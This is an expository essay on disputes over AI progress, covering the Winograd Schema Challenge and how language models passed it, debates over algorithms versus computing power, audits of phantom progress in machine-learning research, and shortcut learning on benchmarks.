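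Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, answered Chomsky in an essay, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. Slides from the MIT Media Lab (2015) list five complaints that Norvig found in Chomsky's position, including that engineering success is irrelevant to science, that modeling linguistic facts is like collecting butterflies, and that statistical models give no insight. Norvig agrees that engineering success is not the goal of science. But he thinks it shows that something is working right, and so is evidence, though not proof, that the underlying model is scientifically sound. He also thinks that science needs both facts and theories, and that Chomsky puts too much weight on theory.

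Chomsky and Norvig disagreed about at least one question that an experiment could answer. In 1957 Chomsky made up two sentences that nobody was likely to have used, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse order. English speakers recognize only the first as grammatical. Chomsky argued that a statistical model would have to treat the two alike, since neither had ever occurred. Norvig replies that this is true only of models that count exact sequences of words. A model can also sort words into classes, learn that words like "green" often come before words like "ideas", and so give a reasonable probability to a pair missing from its training text. He cites one such model, trained on newspaper text, that rated the first sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the second.

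This refutes the claim that statistics can't tell the sentences apart. It doesn't explain why English has the grammar it has, which is what Chomsky wanted from a theory. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Norvig vs. Chomsky and the fight for the future of AI* (2011), Norvig thinks nature may not always have a simple model to find. If he is right about language, the kind of theory Chomsky wanted doesn't exist, and the two men could disagree about that even if they agreed on every test score.

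### Deutsch's claim of no progress

The next year David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing, made the plainest statement of the claim that AI had not advanced. He wrote in an essay for the magazine *Aeon* that the attempt to build artificial general intelligence had made "no progress whatever" in its six decades.

Unlike Searle, Deutsch argued that the right program must be able to think, because the laws of physics allow a computer to imitate any physical process, including a brain. He thought the missing piece was a philosophical theory of creativity, by which he meant the ability to invent new explanations. Programmers can't specify in advance what a new scientific theory should say, so they can't obtain one by listing the right outputs. Deutsch compared waiting for intelligence to emerge from better programs of the existing kind to expecting skyscrapers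 to fly if people built them tall enough.

Like Dreyfus's first-step fallacy, the comparison doesn't show that this particular path must fail. Deutsch's claim depended largely on his definition of general intelligence. If it is a single ability that a program either has or lacks, then no program short of the goal has made any progress, and Watson is no closer than ELIZA. If it is a matter of degree, as in Legg and Hutter's formula, then his claim depends on how broad the programs' abilities were becoming. Even by that measure he had a fair case in 2012, since Deep Blue could not answer quiz questions and Watson could not play chess.

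### Levesque's crocodile

In 2013 Hector Levesque, an AI researcher at the University of Toronto, gave a lecture called "On Our Best Behaviour" at the field's main international conference, where he received its Research Excellence award. He asked whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase, a race in which horses jump over hedges. Few people have considered this, but most can work out that the answer is no, because crocodiles have short legs and the hedges are high.

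A program can get the same answer without reasoning about legs or hedges. It might search a large collection of text for crocodiles in steeplechases, find none, and print "no". Levesque called this a "cheap trick". The method gives the right answer for crocodiles, but it would also give "no" for gazelles, which can jump very well and have never been entered.

Levesque rejected two easy responses to such tricks. One is that human intelligence is itself just a bag of tricks, so a program with enough of them would be intelligent. But people can answer the crocodile question without having seen it before, and a trick that works only on familiar questions doesn't explain how.

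The other response is Searle's, that behavior doesn't prove understanding. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern call his Chinese Room argument vacuous, because a system that behaved so well without understanding would probably not fit inside the universe. Levesque had argued this in 2009 with the example of a man who can't add but has a book that lists the total for every possible set of twenty ten-digit numbers. There are 10²⁰⁰ such sets, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any book that could exist would therefore have to contain a method of adding, and a man who memorized it would have learned to add.

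The example works well against the idea that storage alone could imitate understanding. It works less well against Searle, who gave his man rules to follow rather than a list of answers. Searle could grant that the man had learned to produce the right totals and still deny that the man knew the marks stood for numbers.

So Levesque kept behavior as the standard but wanted better tests of it. Gary Marcus reported the lecture that August in the *New Yorker*, in *Why Can't My Computer Understand Me?* (the blog Really Duck Soup reprints the opening). His example question was whether an alligator could run the hurdles. He was most scornful of the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest based on Turing's test, whose winners he described as "more like parlor tricks". One program had done well by pretending to be paranoid, and others by distracting the judges with one-liners. Marcus was applying "parlor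 tricks" to programs in that one contest, though his later criticism of AI went much further.

Levesque and his colleagues thought the Turing test encouraged programs to use tricks. A machine asked how tall it is has to lie to pass, and the Loebner judges had only five minutes to get past a program's jokes.

### The trophy and the suitcase

Their alternative used Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences with the same two nouns and a pronoun that could refer to either. The sentences differ by only a word or two, but that difference changes which noun the pronoun refers to. In the standard example, a trophy won't go into a brown suitcase "because it's too big", and the contestant has to say which of the two is too big. If "big" is replaced with "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU and had used a similar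 pair of sentences in 1972.

The designers wanted questions that a person could answer without noticing any ambiguity, and that a program could not answer from surface features of the text. They screened out several kinds of weak question:

| Problem | Rejected example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Only one noun makes sense | The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic] | Both nouns must be able to fit the description |
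| One noun is associated with the key word | The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so [fast/slow] | Use a delivery truck instead of a racecar |
| Readers would disagree | Frank was pleased when Bill said that he was the winner | Make Bill a longtime rival, and Frank "vindicated" or "crushed" |

A contestant would see only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that always picked the noun nearest the pronoun would be right about half the time, no better than guessing. Levesque and colleagues thought fifty questions would be enough to rule out luck. They expected the winning program to contain explicitly stated knowledge about space, emotions and social life, but did not require it. If statistical methods worked better, they wrote, "so be it".

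### Davis's worry

In February 2015 Ernest Davis of New York University, who had written most of the schemas, described the worst case for the plan as a program that could solve schemas and do nothing else (Davis 2015, *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*). Such a program might exploit some giveaway in how the sentences are written, or the habits of the few people who wrote them. The number of possible schemas might also be limited enough that someone could program an answer to each. He thought all of this unlikely, or not worth anyone's trouble.

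He suggested mixing the schemas with an equal number of hard pronouns from ordinary text. A program that had found a trick for schemas might get all of those right, but it would be guessing on the rest and would score about 75 percent. He would set the pass mark at about 85 percent. He opposed making programs explain their answers because people often can't explain how they know the answers themselves, and because judges would have to grade the explanations, which would lose the test's main advantage.

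Davis also said that if statistical methods turned out to be enough for working out what pronouns refer to, he would be "ready to believe that they suffice for intelligence generally". He thought this extremely unlikely.

Others had been more doubtful from the beginning. Douglas Hofstadter, whose books include *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, wrote to Davis in 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge with the right resources.

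### How language models passed

At the only official contest, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58 percent on sixty pronoun problems, barely better than guessing. Three years later programs were close to human scores. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis, Morgenstern and Marcus, give results on the standard set of 273 sentences:

| Year | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules combined with web searches | 57.1% |
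| 2018 | Small language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, a Google model, with further training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, a model from Facebook, with further training on similar sentences | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no training for the task | 88.3% |

In one study, people scored 92.1 percent on about half of these sentences. Vid Kocijan, who led the work on the system that scored 72.5 percent, was a graduate student at the time.

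The simplest method uses a language model, which can assign a probability to any text. The programmer replaces the pronoun with each noun in turn, which gives "because the trophy is too big" and "because the suitcase is too big". The model computes the probability of each sentence, and the program chooses the noun from the more probable one, without using any hand-written facts about trophies or suitcases. Researchers trained RoBERTa further on some 40,000 similar sentences written by paid online workers.

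Some of the original questions were easier than intended. One said that Joe had sold his house, bought a new one, and would be moving out of "it" on Thursday, and asked which house "it" meant. A Google search returned 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for "moving out of his new house". A separate study found that simple associations like this were enough to answer 37 of the 273 questions. A program that got those 37 right and guessed on the other 236 would score about 57 percent, roughly what the systems of 2016 and 2018 achieved, so these associations can't explain the higher scores that came later.

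Kocijan and colleagues also report a study by Yanai Elazar and others, who attributed high scores to lenient scoring, remaining giveaways and overlap with the training data. One remedy for lenient scoring is to count a schema only if the program gets both sentences right, since a program that ignores the changed word gets half the sentences right but no complete pairs. When Elazar's group corrected for all three problems, scores dropped significantly. They studied only models that had received extra training for the task, so their result does not directly cover GPT-3.

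Researchers found further evidence using the kind of test Davis had opposed. They wrote correct and incorrect explanations for the answers and had models choose between them. Models that had picked the right noun often picked the wrong explanation.

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the Winograd Schema Challenge, although easy to grade and natural for people, had not adequately tested common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to interpret the pronouns in its sentences because people use it to do so. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) compares the outcome with that of the Turing test, which programs could also exploit without human-level intelligence. Later researchers built tests meant to exclude such tricks.

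This is partly the AI effect again, since Davis had said in 2015 that success by statistics would persuade him, and it didn't. But Hofstadter had made the objection before any program succeeded, and the failed explanations were new evidence, so the revised verdict on the test seems justified.

The test's defeat does not justify calling the models' success a trick, though. Hofstadter expected engineers to build clever methods for one narrow kind of sentence, and Davis's worst case was a program that could handle only those sentences. OpenAI instead trained GPT-3 to predict text of every kind, and it learned to interpret pronouns in the process. Levesque and his colleagues were wrong to think that explicitly stated knowledge was the most likely route to success.

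## Neural networks after 2012: new ideas, more computing power or faulty comparisons

Neural networks produced most of AI's successes after 2012, including the language models that solved the Winograd schemas. Critics discounted these successes in two ways. Some argued that the methods were decades old and had needed only faster computers and more data. Others showed that reported improvements often vanished in a fair comparison. Researchers have since quantified both claims.

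### How old the parts are

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group in Switzerland invented several of the methods, argues in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) that famous researchers often get the credit for other people's older inventions. The table lists the main parts of a modern network and follows Schmidhuber where people disagree about the origin.

| Part | What it adds | Origin |
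|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | Training sets the weights of one layer | Frank Rosenblatt, late 1950s |
| Deep network | Several trained layers, each working on the output of the one below | Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, 1965 |
| Backpropagation | A calculation of how much each weight in every layer contributed to the error | Seppo Linnainmaa, 1970; David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it for neural networks in 1986 |
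| Convolution | One small detector that works everywhere in an image | Kunihiko Fukushima, 1979; Yann LeCun combined it with backpropagation in 1989 |
| Long short-term memory (LSTM) | A way to retain information while reading a long sequence | Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997 |
| Attention | Each word draws on the words most relevant to it | Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, 2014 |
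| Transformer | A network that relies on attention and handles all the words at once | Eight researchers, mostly at Google, 2017 |

Only the first two rows belong to the 1960s or earlier. Schmidhuber looks for the earliest origin he can find, so the strict claim that the ideas are that old fails even on dates that favor it. He also sees a forerunner of the transformer in his own 1991 work, but that is still far too late to support the claim. The looser claim that the main ideas behind the 2012 breakthrough came from before 1990 is much closer to the truth.

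Convolution greatly reduces the number of weights a network needs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels gives the network 10,000 numbers. If the next layer has 3,000 units and each connects to every pixel, that layer needs 30 million weights. A convolutional layer instead slides a small detector across the image, say 5 pixels by 5, and applies the same 25 weights at every position. A hundred detectors need 2,500 weights, plus one constant per detector. A detector that has learned to find an edge in one corner will also find it in the others.

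Attention deals with context. Chawla, Nakov and colleagues (2022), in *Ten Years after ImageNet*, illustrate it with the sentence "Julia is a better language than Python". The network starts with a list of numbers for each word, and the list for "Python" on its own might suggest a snake. The network then revises it:

1. It multiplies each word's list by trained weights to get three new lists, called the query, the key and the value.
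2. It compares the query for "Python" with the key of every word, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose the scores are 2 for "language", 1 each for "Julia" and "Python" itself, and 0 for the other four words.
3. It turns the scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. "Language" gets 44 percent, "Julia" and "Python" get 16 percent each, and the others get 6 percent each.
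4. It adds up the words' values in those proportions. The new list for "Python" now draws mostly on "language", which points to programming.

An LSTM reads a sentence one word at a time, and each step has to wait for the one before. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once, so engineers can divide the work among many processors. The transformer was a new idea, and much of its value came from letting people use more computing power.

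### The ImageNet result of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million hand-labeled pictures. From 2010 a yearly contest used part of it to test programs, which had five guesses to identify what was in each picture from 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, entered a convolutional network now called AlexNet. It had eight layers and 60 million weights, and it took six days to train on two graphics processors, chips designed for drawing images. All five of its guesses were wrong for 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

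Most researchers had dropped convolutional networks in favor of methods with a firmer mathematical theory. Chawla and colleagues give the two usual reasons for the networks' return. ImageNet supplied far more labeled pictures than earlier collections, and graphics processors were well suited to the arithmetic. Their return is the best evidence for the old-ideas claim, because AlexNet resembled LeCun's 1989 networks on a much larger scale.

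Krizhevsky and his colleagues' network ran on new hardware, but it also used a new technique, dropout, which came from the same laboratory in the same year. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. The researchers reported that without it, the network tended to memorize its training pictures and did worse on new ones.

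### Somers, Darwiche and Sutton

In MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), the writer James Somers argued to general readers that recent AI progress rested on old ideas. "AI today is deep learning, and deep learning is backprop," he wrote, referring to backpropagation, and he dated the breakthrough to 1986. He suggested that the field might be at the end of a revolution rather than the beginning. As evidence that the networks' understanding was thin, he described a program that correctly captioned a picture of a pile of doughnuts but then described a girl brushing her teeth as a boy holding a baseball bat.

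Somers was right that backpropagation was old, and engineers still use it to train language models. But backpropagation only calculates how to change the weights. A network's abilities also depend on how its designers connect the units, and the Google researchers had published a new way to connect them, the transformer, in June 2017, three months before his article.

Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, made a more careful case the same year in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017). The paper distinguished two ways of getting a machine to recognize a dog in a hat. In the model-based approach, which AI's founders favored, programmers represent knowledge about dogs and hats, and the program reasons with it. In the function-based approach, which includes neural networks, engineers look for a mathematical function that turns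 pixels into labels, much as a student fits a curve to lab measurements.

Darwiche thought the successes of the 2010s said more about the problems than about neural networks. Researchers had discovered that some abilities people associate with thinking, such as recognizing objects, could be reproduced fairly well by fitting functions. He named three developments behind this:

- More data, faster computers and better statistical techniques had made it easier to fit functions.
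- Researchers had identified useful tasks for which a function of manageable size existed.
- People had started to accept less. Early researchers measured a translation program by how far it fell short of 100 percent, partly because a mistake in an intelligence report could cause a political crisis. A person reading a foreign web page is happy with the gist, so in effect the standard is how far the program rises above zero.

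He wrote that none of these was a major technical breakthrough. Some colleagues objected that he had left out new ways of training networks, such as dropout. He answered that he had counted them as better statistical techniques. He said they deserved credit as science, but anyone forecasting AI's future had to know that researchers had become better at fitting functions and had not found a new theory of the mind.

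The point about lower standards is a good one. The reviewers who judged machine translation a failure in 1966 wanted a much harder service than a web reader needs. But Darwiche's examples of what remained out of reach have not lasted well. He asked whether deep learning could pass a middle-school science test as well as a competent pupil. Two years later Aristo, a program from the Allen Institute for AI, correctly answered more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on a New York eighth-grade science exam. Aristo relied heavily on language models, which also work by fitting functions, so the approach suited a wider range of tasks than his examples suggested.

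In 2019 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of using rewards to train programs, agreed that computing power had made the difference but did not find this disappointing. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built human knowledge into their programs, which helped only for a while. Others used general methods, chiefly search and learning, which kept improving as computers got faster and eventually performed better. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers like to see their own insights at work in a program.

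Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, replied that people had built knowledge into the successful programs too. Convolution is an example, since a person had to notice that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the picture. The disagreement is partly about what counts as human knowledge. Sutton accepted convolution but thought that modern networks needed far less of this built-in structure than their predecessors. Neither essay gives figures for how much of the gain came from computing power and how much from better methods.

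### Measuring better algorithms against more computing

Researchers usually separate the effect of new ideas from that of more computing power by choosing a fixed level of performance and measuring how much computing each year's methods need to reach it. A new method that needs half as much as an old one is twice as efficient, whatever machine it runs on.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace collected records from areas including chess and Go, factoring large numbers, logistics and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as better hardware, although the data were often noisy. Her study is better evidence about programming in general than about neural networks, since most of her areas had nothing to do with them.

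Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI (2020) found that by 2019 a neural network could match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet with 44 times less computing than AlexNet had used in 2012. They estimated that Moore's law, the tendency of chips to double in power about every two years, would have made the same computing only 11 times cheaper over those seven years, so better methods contributed more than cheaper chips on this task.

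Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) gathered more than 200 language model results on two standard text collections, from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given score had halved about every eight months, an improvement of about 2.8 times a year.

To compare this with the growth in computing, suppose that developers use five times as much computing each year and that their methods become three times as efficient. Their effective computing then grows 5 × 3 = 15 times a year. Because the two factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum:

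ln 5 + ln 3 = 1.61 + 1.10 = 2.71 = ln 15

Computing accounts for 1.61 of the 2.71, or about 59 percent, and better methods for 41 percent. This split is quite uncertain because Ho's group gave a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time. At 5 months, efficiency would grow 5.3 times a year, and computing would account for 49 percent. At 14 months, efficiency would grow 1.8 times a year, and computing would account for 73 percent.

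The old-ideas claim is therefore wrong that computers and data deserve all the credit, but computing does deserve more than half across most of this range. Faster machines account for only part of that share. Hernandez and Brown's figure for Moore's law works out at about 1.4 times a year, so developers whose computing grew fivefold a year must have got most of the increase by spending more and using their chips better.

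Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated where the gains in efficiency had come from. Ho's estimate implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small networks with and without the main innovations of those years and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from the literature that other innovations added less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

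They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing. Suppose that an old and a new method start with the same error. Every tenfold increase in computing then cuts the old method's error by 10 percent and the new one's by 20 percent:

| Computing used by the new method | Its error | Computing the old method needs for the same error | New method's advantage |
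|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | None |
| 10 | 0.80 | 131 | 13 times |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 2.3 million | 2,300 times |

These numbers are invented, but the real effect works the same way. By including it, Gundlach's group could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the change from LSTMs to transformers. That figure depends on extrapolation, since nobody has trained an LSTM with as much computing power as a large transformer now gets.

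This is close to the test that would settle the old-ideas claim, in which an old method is given modern computing power to see whether it keeps up. The LSTM, invented in 1997, apparently does not, and methods from the 1960s would presumably do even worse. The result also means that the 59 and 41 percent in the example are not really separate shares, because the transformer would have achieved little on the computers of 1997 and today's computing power would achieve much less without it.

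Small tests can make a newer design look no better than an old one. *Running Fast, Standing Still*, an item in a machine-learning newsletter, reports that the LSTM outscored newer designs on language benchmarks once researchers had adjusted its settings. The finding was fair for networks of the size they tested, but it did not predict the results for networks a thousand times larger.

### How phantom progress arises

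In May 2020 *Science* published an article by Matthew Hutson on studies that had compared old and new methods on equal terms. These included audits of programs for recommending products, matching images, searching documents and shrinking neural networks. *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real*, in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*, reprints the article's opening.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined 18 neural methods for recommending items such as films or articles, all presented at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce the results of only seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods, some decades old, often beat six of those seven. They called the apparent advance "phantom progress".

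The main cause was that researchers tuned their own methods carefully and the older ones badly or not at all. Tuning means choosing the settings that training doesn't determine. One simple method, ItemKNN, recommends items that attract the same people as the items a user already likes. It scores the similarity of items i and j as

s = (rᵢ · rⱼ) / (‖rᵢ‖ ‖rⱼ‖ + h)

Here rᵢ is a list with a 1 for every user who chose item i and a 0 for everyone else, so the top of the fraction counts the users who chose both items. Dividing by the lengths ‖rᵢ‖ and ‖rⱼ‖ corrects for popularity, and h is a setting called the shrink term. Suppose one person has seen two obscure films and nobody else has seen either. With h at 0, the films' similarity is 1 / (1 × 1) = 1. Two popular films with the same 100 viewers get the same score, 100 / (10 × 10) = 1. With h at 10, the obscure pair drops to 1/11, or 0.09, and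 the popular pair only to 100/110, or 0.91. Without the shrink term, ItemKNN can score a coincidence as highly as a well-supported match, so a new method can beat it more easily.

Collaborative Memory Networks, a neural recommendation method, beat ItemKNN on every measure in its designers' tests, but their version of ItemKNN had no shrink term. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned the simple methods, the neural method did not come first on any of its three datasets. On a dataset of product reviews, a program that recommended the most popular items to everyone put the right item in its top five 54 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the neural method.

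Badly tuned comparisons also affect later papers. Researchers often compared their new networks with NeuMF, a network from 2017, as if it were a strong competitor. The audit found that simple methods beat NeuMF on one of its two datasets and a linear method beat it on the other. A paper could therefore report progress over NeuMF even if its network had not caught up with methods older than NeuMF.

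Other gains came from how researchers used the test data, which a sound experiment leaves untouched until the end. In the published code for two of the methods, test scores determined when training stopped. Selecting by test score inflates results. If a method's score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of half a point, reporting the best of 20 runs will overstate its performance by about 0.9 points on average. Many published improvements are only a few points.

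Test data can also be unrepresentative. SpectralCF beat the best simple method by about 50 percent on a dataset that its designers supplied already split into training and test parts. Popular films dominated the test part far more than they would have in a random split. On random splits, SpectralCF found 18.4 percent of the relevant films in its top 20, slightly fewer than a list of the most popular films did, while the best simple method found 29.1 percent. The auditors asked the designers about the data and received no explanation.

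The audit tuned the simple methods afresh but used the published settings for the neural ones. This is a weak objection to its findings, because the designers had reported those settings as best for the same data. One of the seven neural methods, Mult-VAE, beat the nearest-neighbor and similar methods by 10 to 20 percent, but its lead over a well-tuned linear method from 2011 was at most 5 percent and disappeared on some measures. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), a longer version of the study, found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

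### Image matching, search and pruning

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, examined a technique for finding similar images. In metric learning, a network turns each picture into a point, and training should bring pictures of the same kind close together and keep different kinds apart. The oldest rule for this that they tested, from 2006, is the contrastive loss:

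L = max(0, d₁ − m₁) + max(0, m₂ − d₂)

The contrastive loss penalizes the network when two pictures of the same kind are further apart than a set distance m₁, or when two pictures of different kinds are closer together than m₂. Researchers later proposed many replacements, and their papers often reported more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss.

Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low figures for the old rules to a 2016 implementation that used only 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32 pictures. Later papers mostly copied the low figures instead of running the old rules again. Other papers changed the network at the same time as the rule. One widely cited paper used the ResNet50 network, while its competitors had used GoogleNet, which starts with a much lower accuracy on the same pictures.

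They then tested 14 versions of these rules, from 2006 to 2019, with the same network and equally careful tuning. They report how often the nearest picture was of the right kind:

| Test pictures | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best of the later rules |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products for sale online | 73.1% | 76.2% |

Hutson's article slightly overstates the result when it says that accuracy had not improved since 2006, because the best new rules were three or four points better on cars and products. The paper itself describes the improvements as "marginal at best", far short of a doubling.

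*Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar conclusion about search from a longer record. It covered 109 papers that had reported results on the same collection of documents and queries from 2004. It compared them by average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a program lists relevant documents first. The best score, 0.369, came from 2009. Only six of the papers beat the best program of 2004. In a third of all 109, the older method that the researchers used for comparison did worse than the median program of 2004.

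Yang and colleagues also added five neural programs to a well-tuned keyword search, to see whether they improved a strong method as well as a weak one. Only one made a significant difference, raising the score from 0.303 to 0.315. They cautioned that they had tested only one software package's versions of the programs, with a small amount of training data. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports that another group confirmed the finding with more neural methods and completely different code.

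Pruning means removing weights from a trained network so that it runs faster or takes up less memory. Typically, a program scores each weight, for example by its size, deletes the lowest-scoring ones, and trains the network a little more to recover the lost accuracy. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 81 papers and could not establish which methods were best. A quarter of the papers compared their method with no other pruning method, and another quarter with just one. The 81 papers used 195 combinations of data and network, and the most common appeared in only 22 papers.

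Blalock and colleagues found that nobody could measure progress in neural network pruning, not that there had been none. Hutson's article reports this finding as "no clear evidence of performance improvements over a 10-year period", and Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* repeats the phrase among signs that AI is overrated. Blalock and colleagues also found that pruning works, since many methods shrink a network considerably with little or no loss of accuracy. They do support the claim that the ideas are old on one point, because a well-known 2015 paper had reintroduced a method from 1989, apparently because researchers had ignored almost all the early work.

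No one has established why such comparisons were so common. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) suggested that the field's rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers, and incentives to seek citations and attention, which don't always go to good scholarship, may have contributed. None of these requires dishonesty, since a researcher who spends a year on a new method and an afternoon on the old one can sincerely report an improvement that isn't real.

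Faulty comparisons have continued. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning programs, five of them large models trained on data from single cells, that predict how switching genes on or off changes a cell's activity. None beat deliberately simple methods, one of which predicted the effect of changing two genes by adding up the effects of changing each alone. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Shivalika Singh and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. This is the same error as reporting the best of 20 runs. The site's operators disputed parts of the study.

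### Why subfields can stall while the field advances

The audits held everything else constant when comparing methods, which was the right way to test them but excluded some of the largest improvements. In the image-matching study, every rule used the same network, and fairly tuned rules differed by at most five points on the bird pictures. Before any of this training, GoogleNet found a bird of the right species for 41 percent of the pictures, and BN-Inception, a refinement of it, did so for 51 percent. That 10-point gain from changing the network was twice the largest difference between rules. Blalock and colleagues likewise found that pruning a network generally helped less than switching to a better design.

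Critics also can't learn much about the size of the real gains by counting false claims. Suppose researchers announce 100 improvements, each said to make a method 1.5 times as efficient, and 95 of the claims are false. The other five, if they can be combined, still make the method about 7.6 times as efficient (1.5⁵). An auditor who checked a random sample would reasonably conclude that most of the literature was wrong. To show that the whole field had stalled, critics would need to add up the real gains, including those from other subfields.

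In document search, the early neural programs had learned from only 249 queries, with judgments of which documents were relevant. Google's language model BERT had already trained on a huge amount of ordinary text before anyone used it for search, so it needed much less specialized data. Jimmy Lin's 2018 opinion piece on "neural hype" had prompted the search study, and he was one of its four authors. In December 2019 he published a sequel to that piece, "The Neural Hype, Justified! A Recantation". He thought that BERT had brought real gains. His criticism had been correct about the earlier programs, and the improvement came from a general model not designed for search.

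Outside the audited subfields, the 2010s brought several advances that retuning old methods could not explain. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a historical column often scathing about the industry, says that neural networks "exceeded expectations in one application after another". Its examples include programs from the company DeepMind that played Go at the highest level and predicted the shapes of proteins. By the end of the 2010s engineers were using transformers for translation, search and question answering, whereas critics in the 1990s could say that a chess program was no use for anything else. GPT-3, which interpreted the pronouns in Winograd schemas without being trained for the task, appeared in May 2020, the same month as Hutson's article.

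## Shortcuts, leaked answers and tests built to exclude them, 2018–2026

A system can score high on a benchmark without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A regularity that lets it do this is called a shortcut. Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. In 2018 researchers described a neural network that was very good at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers often appeared in its training pictures of malignant lesions.

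Shortcuts are harder to notice than phantom progress because a system that relies on a shortcut really does beat its rivals on the test. An auditor can expose phantom progress by tuning the older method properly.

### Finding the cue and removing it

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, investigated a score that seemed too good. The test gives a claim, a reason and two further statements, and the program has to choose the statement that makes the reason support the claim:

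| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | People can choose not to use Google |
| Option 1 | Other search engines don't redirect to Google |
| Option 2 | All other search engines redirect to Google |

Option 1 is right because people have no real choice if every other search engine sends them to Google. Answering correctly seems to take some knowledge of search engines and monopolies. Yet the best run of Google's language model BERT got 77 percent of the questions right after training on only 1,210 examples, compared with an average of 80 percent for untrained people.

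Niven and Kao looked for words that predicted the right answer, and the strongest was "not". In 64 percent of the questions only one option contained it, and that option was right 61 percent of the time. When they trained BERT on the options alone, without the claim and reason it needed to follow the argument, its best run still got 71 percent.

To remove the cue, they added a mirrored copy of every question. In the copy of the example, the claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly", everything else stays the same, and option 2 becomes the right answer. Any program that looks only at the options, such as one that picks option 1 because it contains "not", now gets one question right and the other wrong. BERT averaged 50 percent on the new test, and its best run got 53.

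Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. That is a fair description of the BERT they trained, but it leaves open whether the problem was the network or its 1,210 training examples, which were full of clues to the answers.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, addressed that question with a similar task, in which a program must determine whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, though it has the same words. McCoy and colleagues suspected that programs answered yes whenever every word of the second sentence appeared in the first. In the standard training set, 2,158 examples fitted this rule and only 261 contradicted it.

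They generated 30,000 new sentence pairs. The rule, or a narrower version of it, gave the wrong answer for half of them. They also added 30,000 other pairs of the same types to BERT's training set, making it about 8 percent larger, and retrained the model.

| Test | BERT with standard training | BERT with the extra pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 84% | 84% |
| New pairs where the rule is right | 95–99% | 100% |
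| New pairs where the rule is wrong | 4–16% | 100% |

Random guessing would have scored about 50 percent on the last row, so BERT's far lower score shows that it was following something like the suspected rule. People did about equally well on both kinds of pair, with crowd workers scoring 76 percent overall and linguists 97 percent.

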